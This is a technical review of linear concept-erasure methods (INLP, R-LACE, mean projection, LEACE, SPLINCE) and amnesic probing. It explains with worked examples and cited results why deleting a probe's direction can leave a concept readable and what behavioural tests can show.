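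When a classifier has few training examples, its direction is unstable, and removing it leaves more of the concept readable. In the study of 150 probes, the researchers trained each probe five times on overlapping parts of its data. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference. Some of each weight vector therefore reflected the particular questions in the training set, and deleting that part does not remove any of the concept.

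Cho and colleagues' results show how poor such a direction can be. They compared two directions in GPT-2. The first has the greatest covariance with the label, which makes it δ for standardised activations. The second comes from linear discriminant analysis, which estimates Σ⁻¹δ from the data. On new questions, the first had an AUROC of 0.719 and the second 0.549. Cho and colleagues attribute the weakness of discriminant analysis to differences between the two classes' covariances, but a bad estimate of Σ would have the same effect. Estimating Σ for 768 coordinates means estimating almost 300,000 numbers from at most a couple of thousand answers, while the mean difference requires only 768 numbers.

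## Which removals leave nothing for a linear probe to find?

To leave no linear information about a binary concept, an eraser has to reduce the mean difference δ to zero. Most of the deletions that failed in the last section took their direction from a classifier. INLP deletes one classifier direction after another until a new classifier fails. R-LACE searches for a direction whose deletion makes every linear classifier fail. Mean projection and LEACE calculate δ from the class averages, so they always succeed on the data used to compute those averages, but these two methods differ in how much else they change.

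### INLP repeats the deletion

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP, which trains a linear classifier, deletes its direction from every activation, and repeats both steps on the result until a new classifier does no better than always predicting the larger class. Each direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so n rounds on a binary concept delete n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that none of the n classifiers INLP trained works on the final activations, but the proof doesn't cover other classifiers. INLP stops when one kind of classifier reaches chance accuracy. That is weaker evidence than equal class averages that a linear probe has nothing left to find.

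The formula for a refitted probe shows why INLP can need so many rounds. Suppose the classes are Gaussian and the coordinates vary independently within each class, with standard deviations σᵢ. The first classifier has weights δᵢ/σᵢ². The second is a combination of δᵢ/σᵢ² and δᵢ/σᵢ⁴, the third also includes δᵢ/σᵢ⁶, and so on. The concept is completely gone once some combination of these vectors equals δ. That requires numbers a₁, …, aₙ for which

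a₁/σᵢ² + a₂/σᵢ⁴ + … + aₙ/σᵢ²ⁿ = 1

in every coordinate where the class averages differ. Each distinct noise level adds an equation and each round adds an unknown. INLP therefore needs as many rounds as there are distinct noise levels among those coordinates. If they are all equally noisy, one round is enough. If all 768 coordinates carry a little of the concept and no two are equally noisy, complete erasure takes 768 rounds and deletes the whole space.

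In the earlier example with δ = (2, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), the noise differs between the two axes. The first round deletes the classifier direction (1, 8) and leaves every activation on a line along (8, −1), where a refitted probe is right 68% of the time. The second classifier can only use that line, so the second round deletes it and moves every activation to the origin. Deleting (2, 1) instead would have erased the concept in one step and kept other information along the remaining line.

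In practice, researchers stop when the classifier's accuracy is close to chance, well before the removal is mathematically complete. Even so, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors and trained 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's 768-dimensional representations of short biographies. The accuracy of predicting a person's profession from those representations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some of those 300 rounds were needed because the researchers also wanted to hide gender within professions, which is harder than hiding it overall. To do this, they trained each classifier on biographies from only one randomly chosen profession.

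### R-LACE searches for the worst direction

The R-LACE paper (Ravfogel et al., 2022) treats erasure as a game. One player chooses a projection that deletes k dimensions from the activations, and the other chooses a linear classifier to minimize the loss on the projected activations. The first player tries to make that loss as high as possible.

This game is hard to solve over projections alone, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore also allows these averages, which are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It alternates between a gradient step that reduces the classifier's loss and a gradient step that changes the matrix to increase that loss, then moves the matrix back into the allowed set. In the R-LACE experiments, the search ended close to a true projection.

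In the biography experiment, the researchers compared R-LACE with INLP when each had deleted the same number of dimensions. They first reduced BERT's activations to 300 dimensions, then retrained the profession classifier after each removal. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.5% of the time.

| Removal | Dimensions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
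| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

One round of INLP had almost no effect on gender accuracy. A hundred rounds hid gender as well as a single R-LACE deletion did, but lowered profession accuracy by 7 points. The number of deleted dimensions doesn't explain all of that drop, since profession accuracy fell only about 2 points when R-LACE also deleted 100 dimensions.

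Ravfogel and colleagues have no formula for the best direction to remove in classification, and their alternating steps are not guaranteed to find the best projection. For a binary concept, the later theorem about class averages identifies that direction. No projection can raise the best classifier's loss above that of a constant prediction, and δ is the only single direction whose removal raises it that far. R-LACE with k = 1 is therefore a slow search for a vector that we can get by subtracting one class average from the other. On biography data, Belrose and colleagues found that R-LACE came close to chance accuracy with a small edit, while LEACE reached chance accuracy and was about a hundred times faster.

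### One projection instead of fifteen

Mean projection uses orthogonal projection to remove a single dimension, δ, and needs only the two class averages. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared it with INLP by repeating the INLP paper's gender experiments on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. They labelled 7,500 words as male, 7,500 as female and 7,500 as neutral, by how each word's vector aligned with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she".

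With only the male and female words, one mean projection brought a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. With all three classes, mean projection used two directions and reached about 34%, where chance is 33%, and INLP reached 34.9% after 12 rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues say INLP usually needs 10 to 15 rounds, but the number depends on the setup. In the R-LACE paper's GloVe experiment, accuracy was still above chance after 20 rounds of INLP.

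Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less than INLP did. The researchers listed the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 randomly chosen words. Of these 120 neighbours, mean projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43.

INLP looked better on two other measures. SimLex-999 tests how well the similarity between word vectors matches people's judgements. The score rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, but to no more than 0.385 after mean projection. WEAT measures how much closer men's names are than women's to stereotypically male words, with 0 meaning no difference. In the test using career and family words, INLP scored 0.008 and mean projection 0.173. Perhaps the extra rounds removed subtler traces of gender that mean projection left behind.

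Haghighatkhah and colleagues used random deletions to test whether removing gender explained INLP's higher SimLex score, which measures how well word vectors agree with human judgements of similarity. They ran mean projection once, then 34 projections along random directions, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The average score was 0.478, and INLP's 0.489 fell within the range that covered 95% of the runs. Even 35 random deletions with no gender removal raised the score to 0.447. Most of INLP's improvement on SimLex therefore has nothing to do with gender, since deleting almost any 35 directions raises the score.

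The WEAT result is similar, except that removing the gender direction matters, because random deletions alone made most scores slightly worse. After mean projection, however, random deletions did at least as well as the later rounds of INLP on two tests. On average, they brought the career-and-family score down to INLP's level and the science-and-art score close to 0, while INLP overshot to −0.310 on the latter.

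### LEACE changes less

Mean projection removes the right direction, but it can change each activation more than necessary. To see why, consider all edits of the form

x′ = x − c(x)δ, with c(x) = v·(x − μ) / (v·δ),

where μ is the overall average activation and v is any vector with v·δ ≠ 0. The number c(x) determines how many copies of δ to subtract. Its average is exactly 1 higher in the positive class than in the negative class, so the subtraction closes the gap between the class averages whatever v we choose.

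Setting v = δ gives mean projection, apart from a constant shift that keeps the overall average in place. LEACE sets v to the classifier direction w = Σ⁻¹δ:

x′ = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀδ).

The classifier weights set how much to subtract, and the mean difference sets the direction.

The classifier is the right tool for setting the amount because c(x) acts as an estimate of the label. If we knew that an example was positive, we would subtract 1 − p copies of δ, where p is the share of positives. If we knew that it was negative, we would add p copies. Without the label, c(x) equals the right amount on average but also contains noise, and the edit adds that noise to the activation. The expected squared change is

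‖δ‖² · (p(1 − p) + 1/s²),

where s is the distance between the two classes' average scores v·x, in standard deviations of the score. The better v separates the classes, the smaller the edit. A good classifier direction is the wrong thing to delete, but it is the best guide to how much of δ to delete.

In the example, ‖δ‖² = 5 and p = 0.5. The classifier w has s² = 5, so the expected squared change for LEACE is 5 × (0.25 + 0.2) = 2.25. δ is a less accurate classifier, with s² = 1.54, so the expected squared change for mean projection is 5 × (0.25 + 0.65) = 4.5.

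In this example, the activation is x = (3, 0.5) and the overall average is at the origin. For LEACE, w = (0.5, 4), so w·x = 3.5 and w·δ = 5. LEACE subtracts (3.5/5)δ = 0.7δ, which moves the point to (1.6, −0.2). For mean projection, δ·x = 6.5 and δ·δ = 5, so it subtracts (6.5/5)δ = 1.3δ and moves the point to (0.4, −0.8). Both edits move the point in the same direction, but mean projection moves it nearly twice as far.

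The next table compares the removals in this example. The total variance of the activations before any edit is 5.5.

| Removal | Expected squared change | Variance left | Accuracy of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 0.69 | 4.81 | 68% |
| INLP, two rounds | 5.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Mean projection | 4.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| LEACE | 2.25 | 3.25 | 50% |
| Subtraction using the true labels | 1.25 | 4.25 | 50% |

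Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest expected squared change of any affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness. This remains true if squared length is measured with the coordinates weighted or mixed differently. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the mean difference by orthogonal projection and undoes the rescaling. For a binary concept, this gives the formula above. Belrose and colleagues also derive the edit in the last row of the table, but it requires each activation's label at the time of the edit, and those labels aren't available when a model is in use.

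Orthogonal projection moves a point to the nearest point on a chosen line or plane, but it usually isn't the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness. Guardedness only requires the eraser to send δ to zero, so the edited activations don't have to lie on the line perpendicular to δ, and another line is usually closer on average. In the earlier example with x = (y + f, f), where y is the concept and f an unrelated feature, mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero and returns (0, f). LEACE uses the second coordinate to work out what the first would be without y, and returns (f, f). Belrose and colleagues use the same example with the coordinates swapped. With y and f each equal to +1 or −1 at random, the expected squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

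LEACE has two drawbacks that mean projection avoids. It needs the covariance of the activations as well as their averages. It can also lengthen an activation, which an orthogonal projection through the origin never does. In the example, it moves (0, 0.5) to (−0.8, 0.1), which is 1.6 times as far from the origin. The largest factor is 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. If the cosine were 0.3, a typical value in the study of 150 probes described earlier, some activations could become more than three times as long.

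Belrose and colleagues saw this kind of growth when they applied LEACE at every layer of a language model. At certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. To prevent this, they mix LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would raise the total variance. Both matrices send δ to zero, so any mixture of them does too, and the guarantee still holds. With exact arithmetic, LEACE always lowers the total variance of the data used to fit it, so rounding error in handling the covariance is a likely cause.

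### Decoding weights and activation patterns

Brain researchers encountered the difference between w and δ before people began erasing concepts from language models. They train classifiers on recordings from many sensors and want to learn from the weights which sensors pick up the brain activity of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against reading the weights this way. In one of their examples, the average signal differs between two conditions only at the first of two sensors. Because the noise at the two sensors is correlated, the best classifier uses the second sensor to cancel noise in the first, and gives the second sensor the larger weight.

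Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a signal shows up in the measurements, and its coefficients form an activation pattern. A backward model recovers the signal from the measurements, and its coefficients are decoding weights, also called an extraction filter. Which model to use depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, while someone communicating with a paralysed patient through a brain–computer interface needs to extract the signal accurately, from whichever sensors help.

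The covariance of each coordinate with the classifier's score converts the classifier's weights into a pattern. For an ideal linear classifier, this pattern is parallel to the difference between the class means. LEACE therefore uses the weights to measure the concept and the pattern to subtract it.

This also means that a deletion based on a trained probe can be repaired by deleting the probe's pattern instead of its weights. At the median similarity in the study of 150 probes, deleting the pattern would leave about 14% of δ's length, compared with 95% or more for deleting the weights. Calculating δ directly is safer when labels are available.

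On the data used to fit the eraser, an error in w makes the edit larger than necessary but leaves the class averages equal. In the example, replacing w with (1, 0), a classifier that is right only 69% of the time, raises the expected squared change from 2.25 to 6.25, which is more than for mean projection, but a refitted probe still finds nothing. But an error in the subtracted direction leaves part of δ behind.

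### Concepts with more than two values

Removing all linear information about a concept with k values can require deleting up to k − 1 directions, because two class averages lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and so on. Sometimes fewer are enough. If the averages for "small", "medium" and "large" lie on one line, deleting one direction makes all three equal.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues extend mean projection to k classes with k − 1 deletions. When we make these one after another, we have to recompute each difference between averages after the previous deletion. Otherwise a later projection can bring back part of a difference that an earlier one changed. For LEACE, put k − 1 independent differences between class averages in the columns of a matrix Δ, and let V = Σ⁻¹Δ. The eraser becomes

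x′ = x − Δ(VᵀΔ)⁻¹Vᵀ(x − μ),

which has the same form as before, with a set of classifiers in V and a set of patterns in Δ.

INLP deletes far more directions when there are many classes, because each round usually deletes as many directions as there are classes. Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. After INLP, a new classifier still did better than always naming the most common part of speech.

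LEACE also applies to concepts measured on a continuous scale, such as a person's age. It removes the covariance between activations and the concept, so linear regression can do no better under squared error than predict the average. The guarantee is narrower for these concepts because it doesn't cover other losses.

### What guaranteed erasers leave in place

Mean projection and LEACE both send the vector δ to zero, and each deletes one dimension. This leaves some freedom in choosing the projection. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents a method, SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), that uses this freedom differently, to protect a second label that matters for some task. For example, it can remove gender from a biography's activations but keep their linear relation to the person's profession.

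Let g be the covariance between the activations and the task label. SPLINCE is the eraser with the smallest expected squared change among those that send δ to zero and leave g unchanged. For a binary concept and a binary task, this is again an edit of the form x − c(x)δ, now with v perpendicular to g.

Suppose g points along (1, 0) in our example. Then v = (0, 1), and SPLINCE moves (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − 2x₂, 0) when the overall average is at the origin. It leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged, while LEACE turns it into (0.8, −0.1) and mean projection turns it into (0.2, −0.4). SPLINCE's expected squared change is 2.5, slightly more than LEACE's 2.25.

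Protecting the task can require a much larger edit when the task and the concept are closely related. SPLINCE's expected squared change equals LEACE's divided by sin²φ, where φ is the angle between g and δ after rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. At 90° the two methods are identical. At 30° SPLINCE's expected squared change is 4 times as large as LEACE's, and at 10° it is 33 times. If g and δ are parallel, no eraser can remove one and keep the other.

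The choice between these erasers often makes no difference to a linear model that we retrain after the removal. Holsteg and colleagues prove that any two projections that send the same vectors to zero lead to the same predictions, provided the model has no penalty on its weights and a unique best fit. For example, mean projection moves the earlier activation (3, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.8), LEACE moves it to (1.6, −0.2) and SPLINCE moves it to (2, 0), but x₁ − 2x₂ equals 2 at all four points. Only this combination and its multiples stay the same when a point moves along δ, and all three erasers preserve them. The erasers place the same information at different points in the plane, and a retrained model can adjust its weights to make the same predictions.

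A probe refitted without a penalty on large weights therefore makes the same predictions after any of these erasers, whether it is trained to predict the deleted concept or anything else. The theorem doesn't apply when logistic regression can separate the classes perfectly, because there is no unique best fit. It also doesn't apply to probes trained with a penalty on large weights, because two erasers can require weights of different sizes for the same predictions.

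Holsteg and colleagues tested the case with a penalty on biographies and on toxic comments in three languages. They varied how strongly the concept was associated with the task in the training data, then tested on data with no association. As the association grew stronger, SPLINCE did increasingly better than LEACE and SAL, both in overall accuracy and in the worst-performing group. (SAL deletes the directions of covariance between activations and labels. For a binary concept, it is the same as mean projection.)

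The position of the edited activations matters most when nobody retrains the layers that read them. In one such test, Holsteg and colleagues gave already trained Llama models unfinished sentences about people in various jobs, such as "the plumber wanted that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each job had one score for gender stereotype, high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and another for factual gender, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They removed the stereotype score from the last layer and used SPLINCE to protect the factual one. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

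| Removal | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, slightly reversing it. They differed far more in how much of the effect of factual gender they kept. SPLINCE kept the most, but even though it preserves the covariance exactly, the effect grew by half in Llama 2 and shrank by about 30% in Llama 3. Holsteg and colleagues have no theory of when protecting the covariance will help, and report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

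Belrose and colleagues found a similar gap when they erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, although both methods remove all linear information about parts of speech from each layer's input. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. SAL also shifts the average activation, while LEACE keeps it fixed, so the choice of projection may not explain the whole difference.

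## What does a leak mean for claims about what a model uses?

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers often delete a probe's direction while the model runs and measure how well the model does its task. They conclude that the model relies on the concept if performance falls a lot, and that the information is present but unused if performance hardly changes. Both conclusions assume that the deletion made the concept unavailable to later layers. That assumption is false when a refitted probe can still read the concept.

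### The usual inference

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied why Llama-3.3-70B meets some mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Using 50 requests, Jalal-Kamali took the difference at layer 40 between the average activations for the two kinds of response, then deleted that direction at all 80 layers. On 50 other requests, clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9. With the two sets of requests swapped, they fell from 23 to 5. Deleting a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23. Jalal-Kamali asks whether the direction is necessary and concludes that it carries most of the behaviour.

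This direction is a mean difference rather than a classifier's direction, but deleting it can still leave a leak. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If their errors are independent and about equally large, each has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the true δ, and deleting either one leaves 42% of δ's length at layer 40. More could remain at the other 79 layers, where δ may point elsewhere. The study doesn't report refitting a probe after the deletion.

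*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a linear probe in the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. On 25 prompts where the model suppressed a true answer, deleting the probe's direction never restored that answer, while deleting a direction tied to the false answer restored it 11 times. The paper concludes that the probe found a real representation that plays no part in sustaining the false answer. This conclusion is fair for the probe's direction, but it extends to the model's whole representation of truth only if no other direction carries the same information.

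A model can depend on a concept and still give the same answers after the classifier's direction is removed. In the earlier example with δ = (2, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), the classifier direction lies along (1, 8). Suppose the next layer decides the model's answer from the score 8x₁ − x₂, which identifies the concept 68% of the time. Removing the classifier direction does not change this score, because (8, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 8).

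Deleting a concept's classifier direction can also have a large effect on a model that doesn't use the concept. In the earlier example with x = (y + f, f), suppose the model's task is to report the sign of the unrelated feature f, which it takes from the second coordinate. Deleting the classifier direction for y, the truth of a statement, replaces that coordinate with y/2 + f. Truth is still readable, but it is now mixed into a coordinate that didn't contain it before, so the model's accuracy on the sign of f falls from 100% to 66%.

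Redundancy makes a mismatch between the probe and the model more likely. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) warned that if activations hold the same information more than once, a probe and the model may use different copies, which may make interventions based on the probe uninformative. Its remedy was to hide random coordinates from the probe during training, which pushes it to use every copy.

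### One direction in small sequence models

Jiang's *Refit the Probe*, a preprint from June 2026, tested the assumption across several kinds of network. Each task requires the network to keep a running record as it processes a sequence of 40 symbols. In Parity, the symbols are 0s and 1s, and the network must output at every position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In S₃, each symbol is one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the network must output which of six possible rearrangements they combine to make. In Dyck-2, the symbols are brackets of two types, and the network must output how many are still open, from 0 to 10.

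Jiang trained five network designs on each task. One was the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The other four, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU, update an internal state one symbol at a time. Using four random seeds for each design on each task gave 60 runs in total. The networks have four layers and 128 coordinates per activation. The concept is always the answer to the task.

After one deletion, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. Both exceptions were Mamba networks on Parity, and accuracy fell substantially in only one of them. For probes with several classes, deleting every direction (ten for Dyck-2) made no difference in the cases Jiang checked.

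Deleting one direction reduced the Transformer's accuracy on Dyck-2 by close to a third, but on Parity and S₃ it reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by only 0% to 4.9%. By the usual inference, the small drop on Parity would imply that networks that solve the task don't use parity, even in the last layer, just before they output it.

An appendix on control directions gives losses on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer, which are hard to reconcile with the 4.9% in the main text. I would therefore not rely on the exact size of these losses.

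 The recovery of the refitted probes doesn't depend on it.

### Deleting until the probe fails

*Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar and colleagues, had already introduced a better test. It used INLP to delete directions until linear classifiers failed, then compared the resulting change in the model's behaviour with the change from deleting equally many random directions. Jiang credits the paper with the method and applied it to the same networks, with a limit of 100 deletions.

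The conclusion reversed on Parity and S₃. In nine of the ten combinations of task and design, the networks lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 0.04 when random directions were deleted. The Dyck-2 results are harder to interpret because INLP always reached its limit there, and deleting 100 random directions out of 128 is itself destructive. After only 32 deletions, though, the Transformer had lost 0.83 and the two Mamba designs 0.56 and 0.67, compared with less than 0.04 for random directions.

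Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and raised the deletion limit to 256 of 768 dimensions. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each model lost. Chance accuracy for the probe is 50% on Parity and 9% on Dyck-2.

| Model and task | Loss, one direction | Loss, INLP | Loss, as many random directions | Refitted probe after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
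| Pythia-160M, Parity | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 53.8% |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck-2 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 42.0% |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck-2 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 49.2% |

The single-deletion results come from the layer where the probe was most accurate, and the INLP results come from the first layer where it became accurate. On Dyck-2, deleting one direction did the most damage four layers before the end in both models, not at the most readable layer. The drop was 0.30 for Pythia and 0.46 for Mamba.

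One small Mamba network trained on Parity behaved unlike all the others. INLP reached chance after 23 deletions, and a refitted probe was right 51.4% of the time, yet the network still solved the task as well as before. This is odd because the deletions were in the last layer, which is normally followed only by a rescaling step and a linear output layer that is itself a linear classifier of parity. Perhaps the rescaling made information linearly readable that wasn't before. Or the probe may have missed something, since an earlier example showed that logistic regression can learn nothing from activations that another linear rule classifies almost perfectly.

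In 12 of the 16 pretrained runs, INLP reached its limit before the probe fell to chance, so the erasure was incomplete. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from a complete erasure. The losses also vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 around Pythia's 0.71 on Parity. The study is a single-author preprint about small models and mostly artificial tasks. These limitations matter much more for the size of the INLP losses than for the finding that the concept stays readable after one deletion, which held for every task and nearly every run.

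Jiang attributes the incomplete erasures to wider layers storing the concept more redundantly. But the number of rounds INLP needs doesn't measure redundancy, and for a two-class concept like parity, deleting δ alone would have been enough on the fitting data. Jiang instead removed up to 256 directions, which may also have contained other information, and removing random directions controls only for the number removed.

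### Amnesic probing with more precise erasers

As a further control for this problem, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the property they had deleted and trained a new output layer to use them. If word prediction recovers, the loss of that information can account for the damage. Across six grammatical properties, they found no relation between how accurately a probe read a property and how much removing it hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample.

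Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the test for three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any deletion, and the table shows its accuracy afterward.

| Property removed | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
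| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech (45 types) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech (12 types) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties, because deleting random directions hurt word prediction more than INLP did. For those two properties, INLP made 779 and 765 deletions in a space of 768 dimensions. Mean projection and LEACE made at most 45 deletions, and both hurt word prediction more than random deletions did for every property. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, compared with 87% to 97% after INLP.

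Refitted probes did about equally badly after all three erasers, scoring within eight points of always guessing the most common label. Yet removing detailed part-of-speech information lowered BERT's performance by 80 points with INLP, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. So the size of a behavioural drop depends heavily on the eraser, even when the probe results are nearly the same. The published figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say repeated runs gave similar results.

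### Features that merely accompany the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that erasing a concept with a probe also removes features that are only correlated with it. Suppose an activation has separate coordinates for a concept and for the model's main task, and the concept's coordinates identify it perfectly. Kumar et al. prove that an SVM trained to detect the concept will still give weight to the task coordinates if these also predict the concept for the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the margin between the classes. Deleting the SVM's direction then damages the task coordinates and usually mixes information about the concept into them.

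To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier had to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "no" and "never". The researchers then ran INLP on data in which the concept and the task label were correlated. Afterwards, the contradiction classifier guessed at random, and classifiers for two sets of Twitter messages fell below 60% accuracy. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all of them used the concept.

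Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues started with a classifier that ignored the concept, using a synthetic dataset where the concept matched the task label 80% of the time. By the point where task accuracy began to drop, the deletions had made the classifier depend on the concept, and changing the concept in the input shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

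Ravfogel replied, in the online comment discussed earlier, that such constructions certainly exist but the methods are effective in practice. He also said that researchers can test how robust the deleted subspace is, and that his group had already acknowledged that the methods rely on correlations. Elazar and colleagues had indeed called the information they removed an approximation and urged caution about interpreting the results causally.

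This reply works better for hiding a concept than for testing whether a model uses it. Someone who wants to keep gender out of a hiring decision may accept losing some correlated information. In a test of whether the model uses gender, the same loss produces a false positive. How often this happens with naturally occurring data is less clear, because Kumar and colleagues set the strength of the correlations themselves.

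Switching to LEACE reduces unnecessary damage but cannot remove this problem. Let the task label m and the concept z each be +1 or −1, equally often, and let them agree 80% of the time. The activation is (m + noise, z), where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. A model that uses only the first coordinate to predict m is right 99.4% of the time. But that coordinate averages 0.6 when z = 1 and −0.6 when z = −1, so it helps to predict z, and LEACE changes it to

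m − 0.6z + noise.

When m and z agree, a signal of only 0.4 is left, and the model's accuracy falls to 87%. Mean projection gives a multiple of the same expression, so the accuracy is the same. Accuracy falls even though the model never used z, because a complete linear eraser has to remove everything that linearly predicts z, including part of m.

Researchers can avoid this by testing on data where the concept and the task are unrelated. Kumar and colleagues also recommend running the eraser on a model known not to use the concept, which should be unaffected. Researchers can also change the concept's value instead of removing the concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that such edits were more reliable than removal, although every method tested had a tradeoff between completeness and preserving other information.

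### What each combination of results supports

The table assumes that the researcher has refitted the probe with enough data and compared the deletion with suitable controls.

| Refitted probe | Model's behaviour | Permissible claim | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Changes more than in controls | Later layers are sensitive to the deleted direction | Whether they need the concept |
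| Above chance | Doesn't change | The task doesn't depend on the deleted direction | Whether the model uses the concept through other directions |
| At chance | Changes more than in controls | The task depends on something the eraser removed | Whether that was the concept or something correlated with it |
| At chance | Doesn't change | The task doesn't depend on what such a probe can read at this layer | Whether the model uses the concept in another form or at another layer |
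| Either | Changes no more than in controls | None about the concept | Whether general damage hides a specific effect |

Refitting a probe after removing a direction is unnecessary if the claim is only about that direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) deleted a probe's direction at one layer of a language model and concluded that the direction has a causal effect, because the deletion changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. That conclusion holds however much of the concept remains readable. The same is true of Jalal-Kamali's finding about clarifying questions, as long as it is limited to the direction.

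If the refitted probe is at chance and behaviour changes, restoring the correct labels and testing on uncorrelated data can strengthen the case that the model uses the concept itself. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may have used the concept only in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues suggest this is why removing phrase-boundary information from BERT's last layer did not hurt word prediction.

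Many erasures lower the probe's accuracy only part of the way to chance. If the model's behaviour then stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the remaining information may be enough for the task. A large change in behaviour is more informative if the probe's accuracy has fallen nearly to chance, as with Pythia on Parity, but it still has to be checked for the effects of correlated features, as it would after a complete erasure.

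## Can a concept return after every linear probe has failed?

A concept can return because linear guardedness limits only what weighted sums of one layer's activations reveal, on average over all examples. A nonlinear classifier, a person who already knows something else about the example, or a later layer of the same model may still recover the concept. The labels a linear classifier assigns can also reveal it when there are more than two possible labels.

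### Classifiers with curved boundaries

Suppose each activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and equal numbers of examples lie at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The concept Z is 1 when the two signs agree and 0 when they differ, which is an exclusive-or pattern. Both classes average (0, 0), so the activations are linearly guarded and LEACE would leave every point unchanged. But the product x₁x₂ is +1 when Z is 1 and −1 when Z is 0, so a nonlinear probe that computes this product can recover Z.

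A small neural network can find this pattern without multiplying the coordinates together. A common type of hidden unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Adding the outputs of two such units, one computing x₁ + x₂ and the other −x₁ − x₂, gives |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. The classes have the same average but different covariances, since the coordinates move in the same direction in one class and in opposite directions in the other. Linear erasers make the averages equal but aren't designed to equalize the covariances.

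Researchers knew from the start that a nonlinear classifier could still read a concept after linear ones had failed. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still identified gender correctly 85.0% of the time. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the test after a single mean projection, the network was right 81.6% of the time, although a linear classifier was close to chance.

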